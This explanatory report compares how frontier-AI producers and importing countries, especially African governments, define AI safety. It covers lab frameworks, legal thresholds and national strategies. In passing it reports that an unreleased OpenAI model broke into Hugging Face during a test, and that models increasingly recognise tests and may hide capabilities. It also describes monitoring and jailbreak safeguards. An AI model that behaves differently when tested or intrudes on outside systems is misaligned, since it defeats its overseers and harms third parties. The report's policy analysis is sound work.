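# Why AI safety priorities differ between countries that build frontier AI and countries that import it

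## Who builds frontier AI, who imports it, and what each means by safety

Frontier AI means general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. A few companies, nearly all in the United States and China, train these models, and people almost everywhere use them. More than a billion people talk to an AI system each week, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026).

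AI safety, the work of keeping AI systems from causing harm, developed mostly around the companies and governments most closely involved in building frontier AI. Their documents focus on engineered pathogens, large cyberattacks and models that escape human control. Governments that import AI write more often about disinformation, jobs, personal data and languages that models handle badly.

### The layers of supply

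An AI service depends on chips, data centres, a trained model, an application and data, and different parties control each layer. In chip production, the UN panel names three steps at which a single company holds 80% or more of the world market. ASML, in Europe, makes the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. TSMC, in East Asia, manufactures the most advanced chips, and Nvidia, in the United States, designs AI processors, so even the United States does not have the whole chip layer at home. In China, Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the main source of AI computing power, at least on rated performance, according to *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI. But Epoch AI estimates in *Geopolitics of AI* that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

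Concentration is easiest to measure in the data centres where chips are installed. According to the UN panel's July 2026 figures, the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI supercomputers in 2025, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. The American and Chinese shares match those in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (April 2025), so the panel's figures probably describe early 2025. Epoch AI used customs records to track the chips themselves, and found in October 2026 that 72% of AI computing power had ended up in the United States since 2022 and about 10% in China. Any figure for China is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of the country's total.

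However, a country can host a data centre without owning it, and have little say over what runs in it. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. Some frontier developers also rent their computing power. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic depend almost entirely on these large cloud companies.

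The UN panel counts 59 notable models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and 13 from everywhere else. Private firms made 91% of them, so companies make most decisions about training data, safeguards and release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives 50 for the United States, 30 for China and 5 for South Korea. Stanford's totals change over time because Epoch AI keeps adding models, including old ones, to the database behind them. Raw counts also understate the American lead. On Epoch AI's capabilities index, with data through December 2025, every model at the frontier since 2023 was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months.

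How users get access to a model matters as much as where it comes from. A proprietary model stays on its developer's servers, and customers use it over the internet. They have no control over it, and the developer can change or withdraw it, as some users of US models found in 2026. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the trained parameters, and anyone may download and run them. Users can then adapt the model and keep sensitive data in the country, and nobody can revoke their access. But they can also remove the safeguards, and the developer cannot see or stop the misuse. Open-weight models are also slightly less capable. Since January 2026, the best ones have lagged the best proprietary models by four months, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

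Importing countries have most control over applications, the products that hospitals, banks and start-ups build with AI. The UN panel reports that AI has helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for diabetic retinopathy, and that it saved patients' sight because an existing care network could follow up. A national regulator can inspect such a network, but it has far less control over properties that an application inherits from the underlying model. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of sexual imagery of children. The developer's training data and safety tuning determine whether a model can produce such images, but they may appear wherever people use the model.

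People speak more than 7,000 languages, but developers train and test models on only a small fraction of them. The UN panel estimates that over 1,000 languages already have the social, digital and data foundations for meaningful inclusion. For those languages, the obstacle seems to be a lack of investment more than a lack of data.

### What makes a country an importer

An importing country, or importer, hosts no frontier developer and relies on models built elsewhere. To choose their twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues classed a jurisdiction as hosting no frontier developer if no developer headquartered there had trained a model with at least 10²⁶ computing operations by 30 July 2026, according to published third-party estimates. They took the threshold from California SB 53 (2025), a state law on the transparency of frontier developers. AGORA's copy of the law defines a frontier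 model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations.

The line is a convenient but rough proxy for capability. Epoch AI estimates that training took about 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max and 3.4 × 10²⁴ for DeepSeek-V3. Applied literally to figures like these, the line would wrongly class China as an importer; Schwab and colleagues set China aside with the United States from the outset. Among American models, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored higher on the capability index than xAI's Grok 4, although Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the line, and Grok 4 took 5 × 10²⁶. Epoch AI labels its GPT-5 estimate speculative.

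The line of 10²⁶ operations will also become outdated. The first model Epoch AI put above it was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025, and *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025), also from Epoch AI, projected around 30 by the start of 2027 and over 200 by 2030. A country could soon cross the line with a model well behind the best. For regulation, the number of operations is only a guide to whether a state has authority over the company at the point where the model acquires its capabilities, which is what matters.

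Between the United States at one end and a country that imports nearly everything at the other, there is a long middle.

| Country | Place in the range |
|---|---|
| China | Producer. Its models trail the American frontier by months, and its developers are short of advanced chips. |
| France | Boundary case. Mistral AI trains and releases general-purpose models below the 10²⁶ line. |
| Canada | Boundary case. Cohere does the same. |
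| South Korea | Importer of frontier models with a real domestic industry: five notable models in 2025. |
| India | Importer with smaller domestic models, such as those of Sarvam AI, and a very large market. |
| United Arab Emirates | Importer with a state-backed developer of open-weight models, the Technology Innovation Institute. |
| Brazil | Importer whose weight lies in its market and its lawmaking. |
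| Kenya | Close to a full importer, though active in drafting rules for foreign developers. |

The order among the importers is a judgement, and ranking them by a different layer would change it. Taiwan is the clearest case, because it imports its frontier models but hosts TSMC, on which every frontier developer depends directly or indirectly. The United Kingdom is also hard to classify. Epoch AI attributes Google DeepMind's Gemini models to both the United States and the United Kingdom, while Schwab and colleagues place the UK among the states with no frontier developer.

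Rich countries such as Germany, Japan and Switzerland also count as importers on this test, so "importer" is not interchangeable with "Global South" or "Global Majority", two labels that many authors use for Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, Oceania and much of Asia. Schwab and colleagues use a narrower term for their own group, "AI middle powers", which leaves out importers with little influence over how others use or regulate AI. Each of the group's twenty jurisdictions must govern models from companies "it cannot license or tax".

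### Strategies, laws and bills

Much of the evidence about what importers want comes from national AI strategies, in which governments set out what they hope to gain from AI, where they mean to invest and, often, which risks worry them. These strategies are not legally binding. A law creates duties for named parties that a court or regulator can enforce. Guidance and voluntary codes, which lawyers call soft law, set out expected conduct but carry no legal penalties. A bill has no force until a legislature passes it.

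Kenya's 2025 strategy promises a channel for reporting serious AI incidents, and its 2026 AI bill would require providers to assess risks. At the end of July 2026, the channel did not exist and parliament had not passed the bill, so developers had no obligations to Kenya under either. Safety provisions are often non-binding elsewhere too. Of the twenty jurisdictions that Schwab and colleagues mapped, sixteen address at least three of four areas (risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting), but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law.

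A strategy is therefore decent evidence of a country's priorities, but a poor guide to what it does in practice. Iluobe and Selvan (2026), in *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?*, a study of AI policy in Africa, warn that such documents tend to express aspirations that exceed a state's capacity to act. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy, by the UN panel's figures, and lacking one does not necessarily mean a country is unconcerned.

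### Two ways of sorting risks

Comparing a company's safety framework, the policy in which it says which dangerous capabilities it tests for, with a government's strategy requires a common vocabulary. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) supply one in the *International AI Safety Report*, which more than 100 experts helped to prepare. They sort the risks of general-purpose AI into three categories:

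- **Malicious use:** people turn AI to harmful ends, through scams and other crime, manipulation, cyberattacks, or biological and chemical weapons.
- **Malfunction:** the system itself goes wrong, either by being unreliable or by escaping human control.
- **Systemic risk:** harm comes from wide adoption, as with disrupted labour markets or the erosion of human autonomy.

The 2026 edition covers only "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of capability, and it drops bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition discussed. Several of these matter a great deal to importers. They still fit the categories reasonably well: a biased model is malfunctioning, and a general loss of privacy is systemic. The EU's AI Act and its accompanying code of practice use "systemic risk" differently, to include help with weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, which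 Bengio and colleagues class as malicious use and malfunction respectively.

Iluobe and Selvan instead divide risks by timescale and tractability. Proximate risks are near-term harms from systems already in use, such as disinformation, surveillance, algorithmic bias and cybercrime. A state can deal with many of them through its own regulators. Structural risks build up more slowly and cross borders. They include AI-enabled concentration of power in a few states or companies, weakening democratic accountability, dependence on infrastructure designed elsewhere, and advanced systems that pursue goals at odds with human welfare. Iluobe and Selvan don't rank one kind above the other, and they note that the two interact, since widespread disinformation can weaken the oversight that keeps power in check.

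This distinction cuts across the three categories. An election deepfake is a proximate risk from malicious use, while loss of control is a structural risk from malfunction. Bengio and colleagues class job losses as systemic, but Iluobe and Selvan count labour-market disruption among the proximate concerns they find in African documents. The structural category is broad enough to include both a minister's fear of dependence on one foreign supplier and a researcher's fear of a model that resists shutdown. A strategy can omit loss of control and still discuss dependence at length, so it helps to keep the two apart.

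### What "safe" means to a developer and to a health ministry

Suppose a company in Nairobi builds a chatbot on an imported model, and patients ask it in Kiswahili about symptoms and doses. The UN panel notes that one in four chatbot conversations reportedly concerns health or wellness. Language models can present invented facts fluently and confidently, and they produce unsafe output more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English.

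If the chatbot also gives a wrong dose of a common drug, and 200 patients in different towns come to serious harm over a year, the health ministry would clearly see a safety failure. California's law would not count this as a catastrophic risk, which requires a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things: given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or evaded the control of its developer or user. Bad advice to one patient at a time meets neither condition. The law requires developers to list the languages a new frontier model supports, but not to show how safely it performs in each.

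The developer's definition is reasonable, because a company that sells one model worldwide is the only party able to stop it from helping with a weapon. The ministry has to ask questions that no test at the developer's headquarters can settle, such as whether the bot recognises local drug names and whether a nurse is there to catch a mistake. The UN panel finds that AI in health has brought benefits in places that already had clinics able to take referrals and follow up with patients, and where the tools were reliably translated into the languages people speak. Under both definitions, a model is unsafe if it refuses a dangerous request in English but grants it in Kiswahili.

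## How frontier laboratories choose the risks they guard against

Safety frameworks set out which dangers would lead a developer to delay a model or add protections to it. Anthropic issued its first framework in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December. At the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, companies voluntarily committed to publish frameworks for severe risks (Ireri, Abungu and colleagues, 2026, *Assessing the Case for Africa-Centric AI Safety Evaluations*). Twelve companies issued or updated one in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues. Because the Seoul commitments concern catastrophic risks, a company can leave job losses or a model's poor Kiswahili out of its framework without breaking them.

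### From threat model to release decision

A framework starts from a threat model, an account of who could cause what damage and by what route. One threat model in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concerns people with roughly an undergraduate science education who want to make and use a known type of chemical or biological weapon. The matching capability threshold is the point at which a model could significantly help them. On 2 December 2026, Anthropic still listed version 3.4, in effect since 8 July, as current.

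The developer then tests whether a model has reached the threshold. Anthropic used to specify some of these tests beforehand. It now says it cannot give much advance detail about which evaluations will settle the question, and relies on a reasoned argument from the best available evidence. That evidence is often inconclusive. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices building biological weapons. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, which can hide their capabilities.

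Anthropic's safeguards against these weapons include classifiers, smaller AI systems that screen conversations and block dangerous ones. The company also pays outsiders to find jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its restrictions, and guards the model's parameters against theft.

Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it must explain why the benefits of its models justify the remaining risks. The chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer have the final say on release. If the justification depends heavily on the claim that other companies' models pose similar dangers anyway, the board and a separate oversight body, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, must also approve.

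Crossing a threshold used to have firmer consequences. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. Since February 2026, it has separated what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it does not promise to follow the recommendations unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. That may be true, but the change means that governments can't treat a threshold as a guarantee.

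OpenAI went through the same steps with its Astra model. In August 2026, it had preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity, and further tests persuaded it that Astra did. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. The finding did not rule out a release, but it required stronger safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, describes one of them, a monitoring system that checks the model's internal activity at every token (a small unit of text). This monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed.

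That monitoring was not running on the unreleased OpenAI model that had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a test. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. Because frameworks tie safeguards to measured ability, a model that its developer underrates gets too few safeguards.

### The lists side by side

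The risks in the table come from Anthropic's policy, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), and Ireri and colleagues' summary of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. OpenAI puts a danger in a "research category" if it could cause severe harm but does not yet meet all the company's criteria for tracking.

| Risk | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | Separate thresholds for known and novel weapons | Tracked | Covered |
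| Nuclear and radiological weapons | No threshold | Research category | Covered |
| Cyberattacks | No separate threshold | Tracked | Covered |
| AI that automates AI research | Threshold | Tracked | Covered |
| Models that act against their developers' intentions | Threshold, for sabotage | Research categories, such as undermining safeguards | Covered |
| Harmful manipulation of people | No threshold | Outside the framework since April 2025 | Covered |

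OpenAI's list may soon change. The company announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, most of which dates from 2023, because it no longer fit the systems OpenAI was building.

In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety, published a *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* in July 2025. They set "red lines" for outcomes they consider intolerable and "yellow lines" as early warnings. Their list of risk areas is close to Google's: cyberattacks, biological threats, large-scale persuasion and manipulation, and loss of control.

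The resemblance extends to research priorities. Staff from Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei contributed to the 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026), as did staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. This research agenda includes cyber misuse, biological and chemical security, and oversight of automated AI development. It is weaker evidence of a company's priorities than the company's own framework, because contributing to it doesn't oblige anyone to delay a model. An official from India's IT ministry also took part, so the agenda isn't solely the producers' work.

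### How large, and how new

A risk has to pass two main filters to get onto these lists, and one of them is the scale of harm. Ireri and colleagues report that OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. They attribute the same figures to Anthropic, but version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy contains no general figure. It applies "catastrophic risk" to the most severe potential harms, such as existential threats or "fundamental destabilization of global systems". For novel weapons, the policy's benchmark is an event at least as bad as COVID-19. Google DeepMind judges severity by the capability level at which a given risk could become severe.

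Lawmakers have set lower thresholds for catastrophe than the laboratories. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, and New York's RAISE Act, according to Ireri and colleagues, sets it at 100. Each law also has an alternative threshold of about $1 billion in damage. Two thousand deaths, the least that "thousands" could mean, is forty times California's figure. GovAI notes that the companies' frameworks served as a foundation for both laws and for parts of the EU's rules, so legislators seem to have kept the laboratories' idea of catastrophe but lowered the threshold.

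Companies now work with two definitions of risk, their own and the legal one. Anthropic covers the statutory thresholds in separate compliance documents. OpenAI (2026) uses a *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how it meets the Californian and European requirements, but still bases its approach on the *Preparedness Framework*.

All these figures are absolute rather than scaled to the size of the country harmed. Hundreds of billions of dollars is more than most African countries produce in a year. Ireri and colleagues propose using 5% of a country's GDP instead.

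The other filter is how much a model raises the chance of harm above what it would be without the model. A model that only repeats what a search engine already supplies adds little risk by this measure. Anthropic applies the idea to novel weapons by imagining a well-funded team with access only to the best AI of 2023. A model crosses the threshold if it can replace one of the few hundred leading specialists the team would have had to recruit.

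According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, OpenAI counts a capability as relevant only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible.

Many of the harms that worry importing governments fail at least one of the laboratories' criteria. The Nairobi chatbot's 200 victims are too few and too scattered. Online fraud is severe in total, but it is an old crime that AI makes cheaper to commit. The requirement that a danger be measurable probably also creates a less obvious bias against harms in small languages. Few tests exist in those languages, so developers know least about the harms that occur in them, and a framework that requires measurement will tend to leave those harms out.

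### Manipulation, jobs and small languages

The laboratories disagree most about election manipulation. OpenAI tracked persuasion in its original framework and removed it in April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) described the change as the company no longer seeing mass manipulation as a critical risk. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, the company still handles persuasion through its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, and through limits on using its tools for political campaigns and lobbying. It also investigates misuse of its products and publishes some of its findings in threat reports. Google DeepMind, by contrast, keeps harmful manipulation in its framework alongside weapons and cyberattacks.

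Bengio and colleagues report that in experiments AI-generated content can be as persuasive as content written by people. A laboratory could cite this finding either to leave manipulation off its list of risks or to include it. If a model is no more persuasive than a human propagandist, it does not pose a new kind of danger. But a model needs no rest or wages, and it can hold a million conversations at once in languages that few foreign agents speak. Google's and Shanghai's choices show at least that a developer can take the severity test seriously and still include manipulation.

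A capability threshold can delay a model before anyone uses it, but a company can enforce its rule against political campaigning only after it notices a violation. A government facing an election therefore depends on the company to recognise the campaign, which is harder in a country where the company has no staff and its models work poorly in the local language.

Laboratories treat job losses mainly as a question for public policy. In its June public policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) lists the economic transition for workers beside AI literacy, deepfakes and the safety of young users. For concerns outside its framework, Anthropic refers to its Usage Policy and its research on societal impacts. Neither company makes a model's release depend on its effect on employment. This position is fairly easy to defend because a firm cannot run a country's unemployment insurance, though its decisions about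 what to automate affect how many people need it.

Research and product teams usually handle poor performance in small languages. Google's 1,000 Languages Initiative, announced in 2022, aims to build a model that supports the thousand most widely spoken languages. Such a programme can do a great deal of good, but it has no threshold, so if a model gives unreliable medical advice in Hausa, the laboratory can keep selling it while improving the next version.

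### The case for putting catastrophe first

The laboratories' best argument is that some harms can't be undone. A court can overturn a biased loan decision and compensate the applicant, but nobody can recall a released pathogen, or a model's parameters once someone has stolen or published them. This is a good reason to act before the damage occurs, even when the probability is low. It is a weaker reason to leave smaller harms to others, because compensation depends on working courts and regulators. In a country without them, a wrongful denial of credit or treatment may be permanent for the person concerned.

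The global reach of frontier models is another reason to rank risks as the laboratories do. One company's model runs in most countries, so a single failure of its safeguards could help attackers anywhere. A pandemic started with the help of a model built in California would reach Kenya, which has fewer hospital beds and no influence over the model. Importing countries therefore have a strong interest in the laboratories' work to prevent the use of biological weapons, even if their own strategies never mention such weapons.

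Developers also point to their control over the model. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system to build a biological weapon depends on its developers' safeguards and how they test them. He argues that loss of control likewise depends on how carefully a company trains a model and whether it will hold the model back when something looks wrong.

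However, the argument from control applies to more risks than the laboratories use it for. If a model fails to refuse harmful requests in Kiswahili, only its developer can fix the model itself. By the laboratories' own reasoning, that defect belongs on their list, at least where the requests concern weapons or cyberattacks. Irreversibility and scale can justify putting catastrophe first, but control over the model does not justify ignoring weaknesses in small languages.

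### Automated AI research and the pace of development

In 2026 the laboratories gave more attention to recursive self-improvement, a danger even further from a health ministry's concerns. If AI systems can do most AI research, each generation could help build a more capable one, and capabilities might improve faster than anyone can test them.

Anthropic's threshold for automated research is met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. It is also met if AI progress runs at double its normal rate, fitting two years of progress into one, as long as automation is plausibly the cause and the speedup seems likely to lead to further acceleration. If the effective scale of AI training normally grows ninefold a year, a doubled rate would make it grow about 81-fold, because growth compounds.

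This is hard to measure, and Anthropic has revised the definition more than once. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold, but wrote that ruling this out with confidence was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. On 9 November, it wrote that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the current threshold, though it was uncertain. The next day, it told investors that it had met that threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the regulatory filing, which bases this claim on expected future models and the company's overall rate of progress. The two November statements are compatible because the first concerns a single model and the second concerns a trend.

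Under the policy, meeting the threshold calls for much stronger security, near-complete records of AI development inside the company and more thorough tests of whether models have dangerous goals, but it does not automatically stop development. Anthropic promises to delay only in certain cases, for instance if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. The policy allows the company to do more, and on 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Pausing releases does not by itself remove the danger from automated research, which comes from the models that a company uses internally.

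Amodei wants to slow AI development enough to manage the risks. He considers stopping it neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. His outline for legislation covers risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the laboratories, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and government power to set the pace of frontier development. One speed limit would be a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. Anthropic plans a more detailed policy framework on the pace of development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

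OpenAI also supports pacing, and is more open about why the question arises. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI* describes building an automated AI researcher as part of the company's first goal, along with finding ways for people to stay involved in the self-improvement loop. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* lists pacing the frontier as one of three policy aims, to be pursued through government measures and collective action by laboratories. So the company is trying to build the capability it wants governments to help slow down. It would presumably argue that somebody will build it, and that a developer who has the system can study how to keep it under control.

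Importers have a small part in these plans. Amodei's earlier proposal would have industry and democratic governments, possibly including those of Brazil and India, set the pace, but the only country he names for coordination with the United States is China. Yet importers have a direct interest in the outcome. In its policy, Anthropic cites rapid disruption of the global balance of power as one reason to worry about automated research, and Iluobe and Selvan include concentrated power among their structural risks. A laboratory and an African government might therefore agree that this danger is serious, despite their opposite positions.

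### Racial harm in the safety literature

The laboratories' priorities also appear in academic research. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026), written with Serena Oduro of the Data & Society Research Institute, examined 69,290 papers that ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. A language model sorted the papers by subject using their titles and abstracts. Safety research grew from 0.5% of the total in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025 and overtook ethics research. Of the 2,182 safety papers, eight mentioned race, and none named Black or African-diaspora communities.

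Silva and Oduro argue that this reflects a judgement about whose suffering counts as catastrophe and whose counts as mere bias. They stated in advance which results would contradict their argument, such as race-focused research growing alongside safety research at the mainstream conferences. They also found that safety and ethics papers differed widely in method and subject. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, and only 11% mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78% of ethics papers.

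A defender of the field can reply that the way papers were sorted produced much of the result. Each paper could belong to only one class. Ethics was defined to include discrimination, while safety covered misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A study of racist output from a chatbot would therefore normally be classed as ethics, even if its findings mattered to safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge that these definitions were their main design decision. Race is also rare across the whole collection. The 254 papers that focus on it make up about 0.4% of the total, and about the same share of safety papers mention it, though a mention is an easier test to pass. Specialisation is also normal in research, and a conference on earthquake engineering would not be expected to cover housing discrimination.

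The reply shows that the figure of eight papers is weak evidence of neglect by safety researchers. It does less to answer the concern about priorities, because the division of labour extends beyond conferences. Unlike most research on discrimination, research on catastrophic risks feeds into frameworks that can delay a release. There are exceptions. Silva and Oduro note that NVIDIA's framework covers "unlawful discrimination at scale" and requires an independent ethics committee to review such cases. Cohere, the Canadian developer, includes discriminatory outcomes among the harms of ordinary, non-malicious use.

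## What African strategies put first

African governments set out their priorities in national AI strategies and in a joint strategy that the 55-member African Union (AU) adopted in Accra in July 2024. The joint strategy is soft law, so the AU can advise its members and help them raise money, but they decide whether to act.

The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) has five focus areas: harnessing AI's benefits, reducing its risks, building capabilities such as electricity supply and skills, cooperating across borders, and attracting investment. The main text adds governance as a sixth. One of the fifteen areas for action covers technical standards for safety and security.

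To estimate AI's benefits, the AU cites the consultancy PwC, which estimated that AI could contribute as much as $1.5 trillion to Africa and equated that sum with 6% of GDP. But 6% of the roughly $3.4 trillion GDP that the AU gives elsewhere would be only about $200 billion. The AU also concedes that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa is lacking.

### Risks in the African Union's strategy

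The AU names risks in all three categories that Bengio and colleagues use. Its examples of malicious use include disinformation, election manipulation, unlawful surveillance, fraud, cyberattacks and sexual images of children. Its examples of malfunctions include biased systems and systems whose decisions cannot be explained. It also describes a military danger, in which an AI system wrongly predicts a conflict and each side arms in response to the other.

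Systemic risks form the longest group and include job losses, wider gaps between men and women, strain on water supplies, electronic waste and the misuse of indigenous knowledge. The AU also warns that AI built outside Africa may undermine national sovereignty. Iluobe and Selvan would call this a "structural risk" because it concerns dependence, but the AU uses that term for gender inequality, job losses, unequal access to AI and threats to intellectual property.

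The AU's list of main risks and its chapter on safety both leave out biological weapons, chemical weapons and models that escape human control. The AU mentions existential risk once, when it recommends that its Commission lead Africa's part in global debates about "future planetary and existential risks of AI".

Ignorance probably doesn't explain the gap. The AU took part of its safety chapter from an annex to a UK government discussion paper on frontier AI. It also recalls a 2021 resolution in which the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on states to keep AI under human control. So the AU was familiar with the idea of control, but more as a duty of states than as a technical problem with models.

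Two of the AU's proposals could apply to advanced systems. It wants members to write rules for "advanced and complex AI Systems", and it proposes a regional ethics board to review plans for large-scale systems that could significantly affect African societies. No frontier developer has its headquarters in Africa, so the board would have little to review unless foreign developers submitted their plans.

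The AU set aside 2025 and 2026 for governance frameworks, national strategies, fundraising and training. It also planned to create an advisory board and designate centres of excellence in those years. After a review in 2027, the main projects would start in 2028.

There is little evidence of progress. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* (Segun, Adams and colleagues, 2025) reports that by August 2025 the AU had appointed experts to advise it on AI, peace and security, but no African country hosted an AI safety institute. In July 2026, *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) still proposed a regional institute under the AU, which suggests that none existed.

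National strategies have advanced more visibly. In July 2024, the AU counted six countries with a stand-alone AI strategy. Two years later, Iluobe and Selvan could draw on strategies or policy frameworks from nine other countries, although one of these, South Africa, had already withdrawn its draft policy. It is unclear how much of this the AU brought about.

### How Iluobe and Selvan scored the documents

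Iluobe and Selvan studied 35 speeches, press releases and statements that ten governments and the African Union (AU) issued between 2023 and 2026. They also studied the strategies or policy frameworks of thirteen countries, plus the AU's own. The collection was too small and varied to sort by topic with software, so they read every document in full and scored it by hand.

The researchers judged how much each strategy emphasised development, how prominent safety was and how specific the plans were. They also labelled its tone as enthusiastic if it presented AI as an opportunity, instrumental if it presented AI as a development tool that needs managing, or cautious if it presented AI as an area that calls for restraint.

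All fourteen strategies scored high on development. Nigeria ties AI to its goal of a trillion-dollar economy, and Rwanda wants to be the continent's AI hub. Benin and Mauritania, which have less digital capacity, use similar language. Safety scores varied much more. A dash in the table means Iluobe and Selvan gave no score.

| | Tone of strategy | Safety in strategy | Safety in statements |
|---|---|---|---|
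| Morocco | Cautious | High | High |
| Nigeria | Instrumental | High | Medium |
| Kenya | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| African Union | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium-high |
| Ghana | Enthusiastic | Medium-high | Medium |
| Rwanda | Instrumental | Medium-high | Medium |
| Ethiopia | Instrumental | Medium-high | Low |
| South Africa | Cautious | Medium | Medium-high |
| Côte d'Ivoire | Enthusiastic | Low | Low |
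| Zambia | Instrumental | Low | Low |
| Senegal | Enthusiastic | Low | – |
| Egypt | Enthusiastic | Low | – |
| Benin | Instrumental | Low | – |
| Mauritania | Instrumental | Low | – |
| Uganda | – | – | Low |

Where governments did discuss safety, they wrote mostly about disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity and jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little about concentrated power, the erosion of democracy, technological dependence or the risks of increasingly capable models.

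Governments also seem to talk about safety less than they write about it. Of the nine countries with scores in both columns, four score lower for their statements than for their strategies, with Ethiopia dropping the most, and only South Africa scores higher. Ministers may leave discussion of risks to the officials who draft strategies. But the 35 statements come from eleven bodies, about three each, so one unusual speech could change a country's score.

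Ethiopia's split probably explains why the study's country groupings don't match its safety scores. In their discussion, Iluobe and Selvan group Ethiopia with Zambia, Côte d'Ivoire and Senegal as countries that focus on adoption, even though they gave its strategy the same safety score as Kenya's. They also call Nigeria intermediate, although its strategy is one of only two with a high score. They seem to have combined the two sets of documents.

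The scores are hard to check. Iluobe and Selvan explain what each column measures, but not what separates medium from medium-high, and they do not report whether a second reader agreed with the scores. Their specificity rating barely distinguishes the strategies, since thirteen of the fourteen received "substantive", the highest mark they awarded. Language may also have affected the scores. They left out some statements because of translation problems, and five of the six strategies that scored low on safety come from countries where French or Arabic is an official language. Morocco's high score is evidence against this explanation, since Arabic is an official language there too.

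These weaknesses hardly affect the finding on development, where every strategy got the same score. But they are a good reason not to rely on the finer rankings, such as whether Ghana's strategy emphasizes safety more than South Africa's.

### Five national approaches

Kenya, Nigeria and Morocco all give safety a prominent place, but they mean different things by it. According to Iluobe and Selvan, Kenya's strategy covers data colonialism, job losses and platform power. Critics use the term "data colonialism" for foreign companies taking a country's data and returning little to its people. Platform power is the hold large online companies have over the markets they run.

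Iluobe and Selvan's finding that structural risk is almost absent from African strategies is too broad. They present Kenya as an example of attention to near-term risks, but its concerns about data colonialism and platform power are largely about dependence and concentrated power, which they define as structural. The African Union's worry about sovereignty also fits that definition. African governments do raise dependence, though briefly, but they hardly mention loss of control.

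As Segun and colleagues describe Kenya's Digital Masterplan, an earlier document, the government also wanted assurance that AI systems would operate in a controlled and well-understood way before anyone deployed them broadly. Frontier developers would struggle to give that assurance because their own tests are often inconclusive.

Nigeria's strategy has a formal framework for assessing risk and sorts risks into explicit categories. Of the five strategies, it is the closest in form to a laboratory's safety framework. After an assessment, however, a laboratory can hold back its own model, whereas a government needs legal powers over the supplier to do the same.

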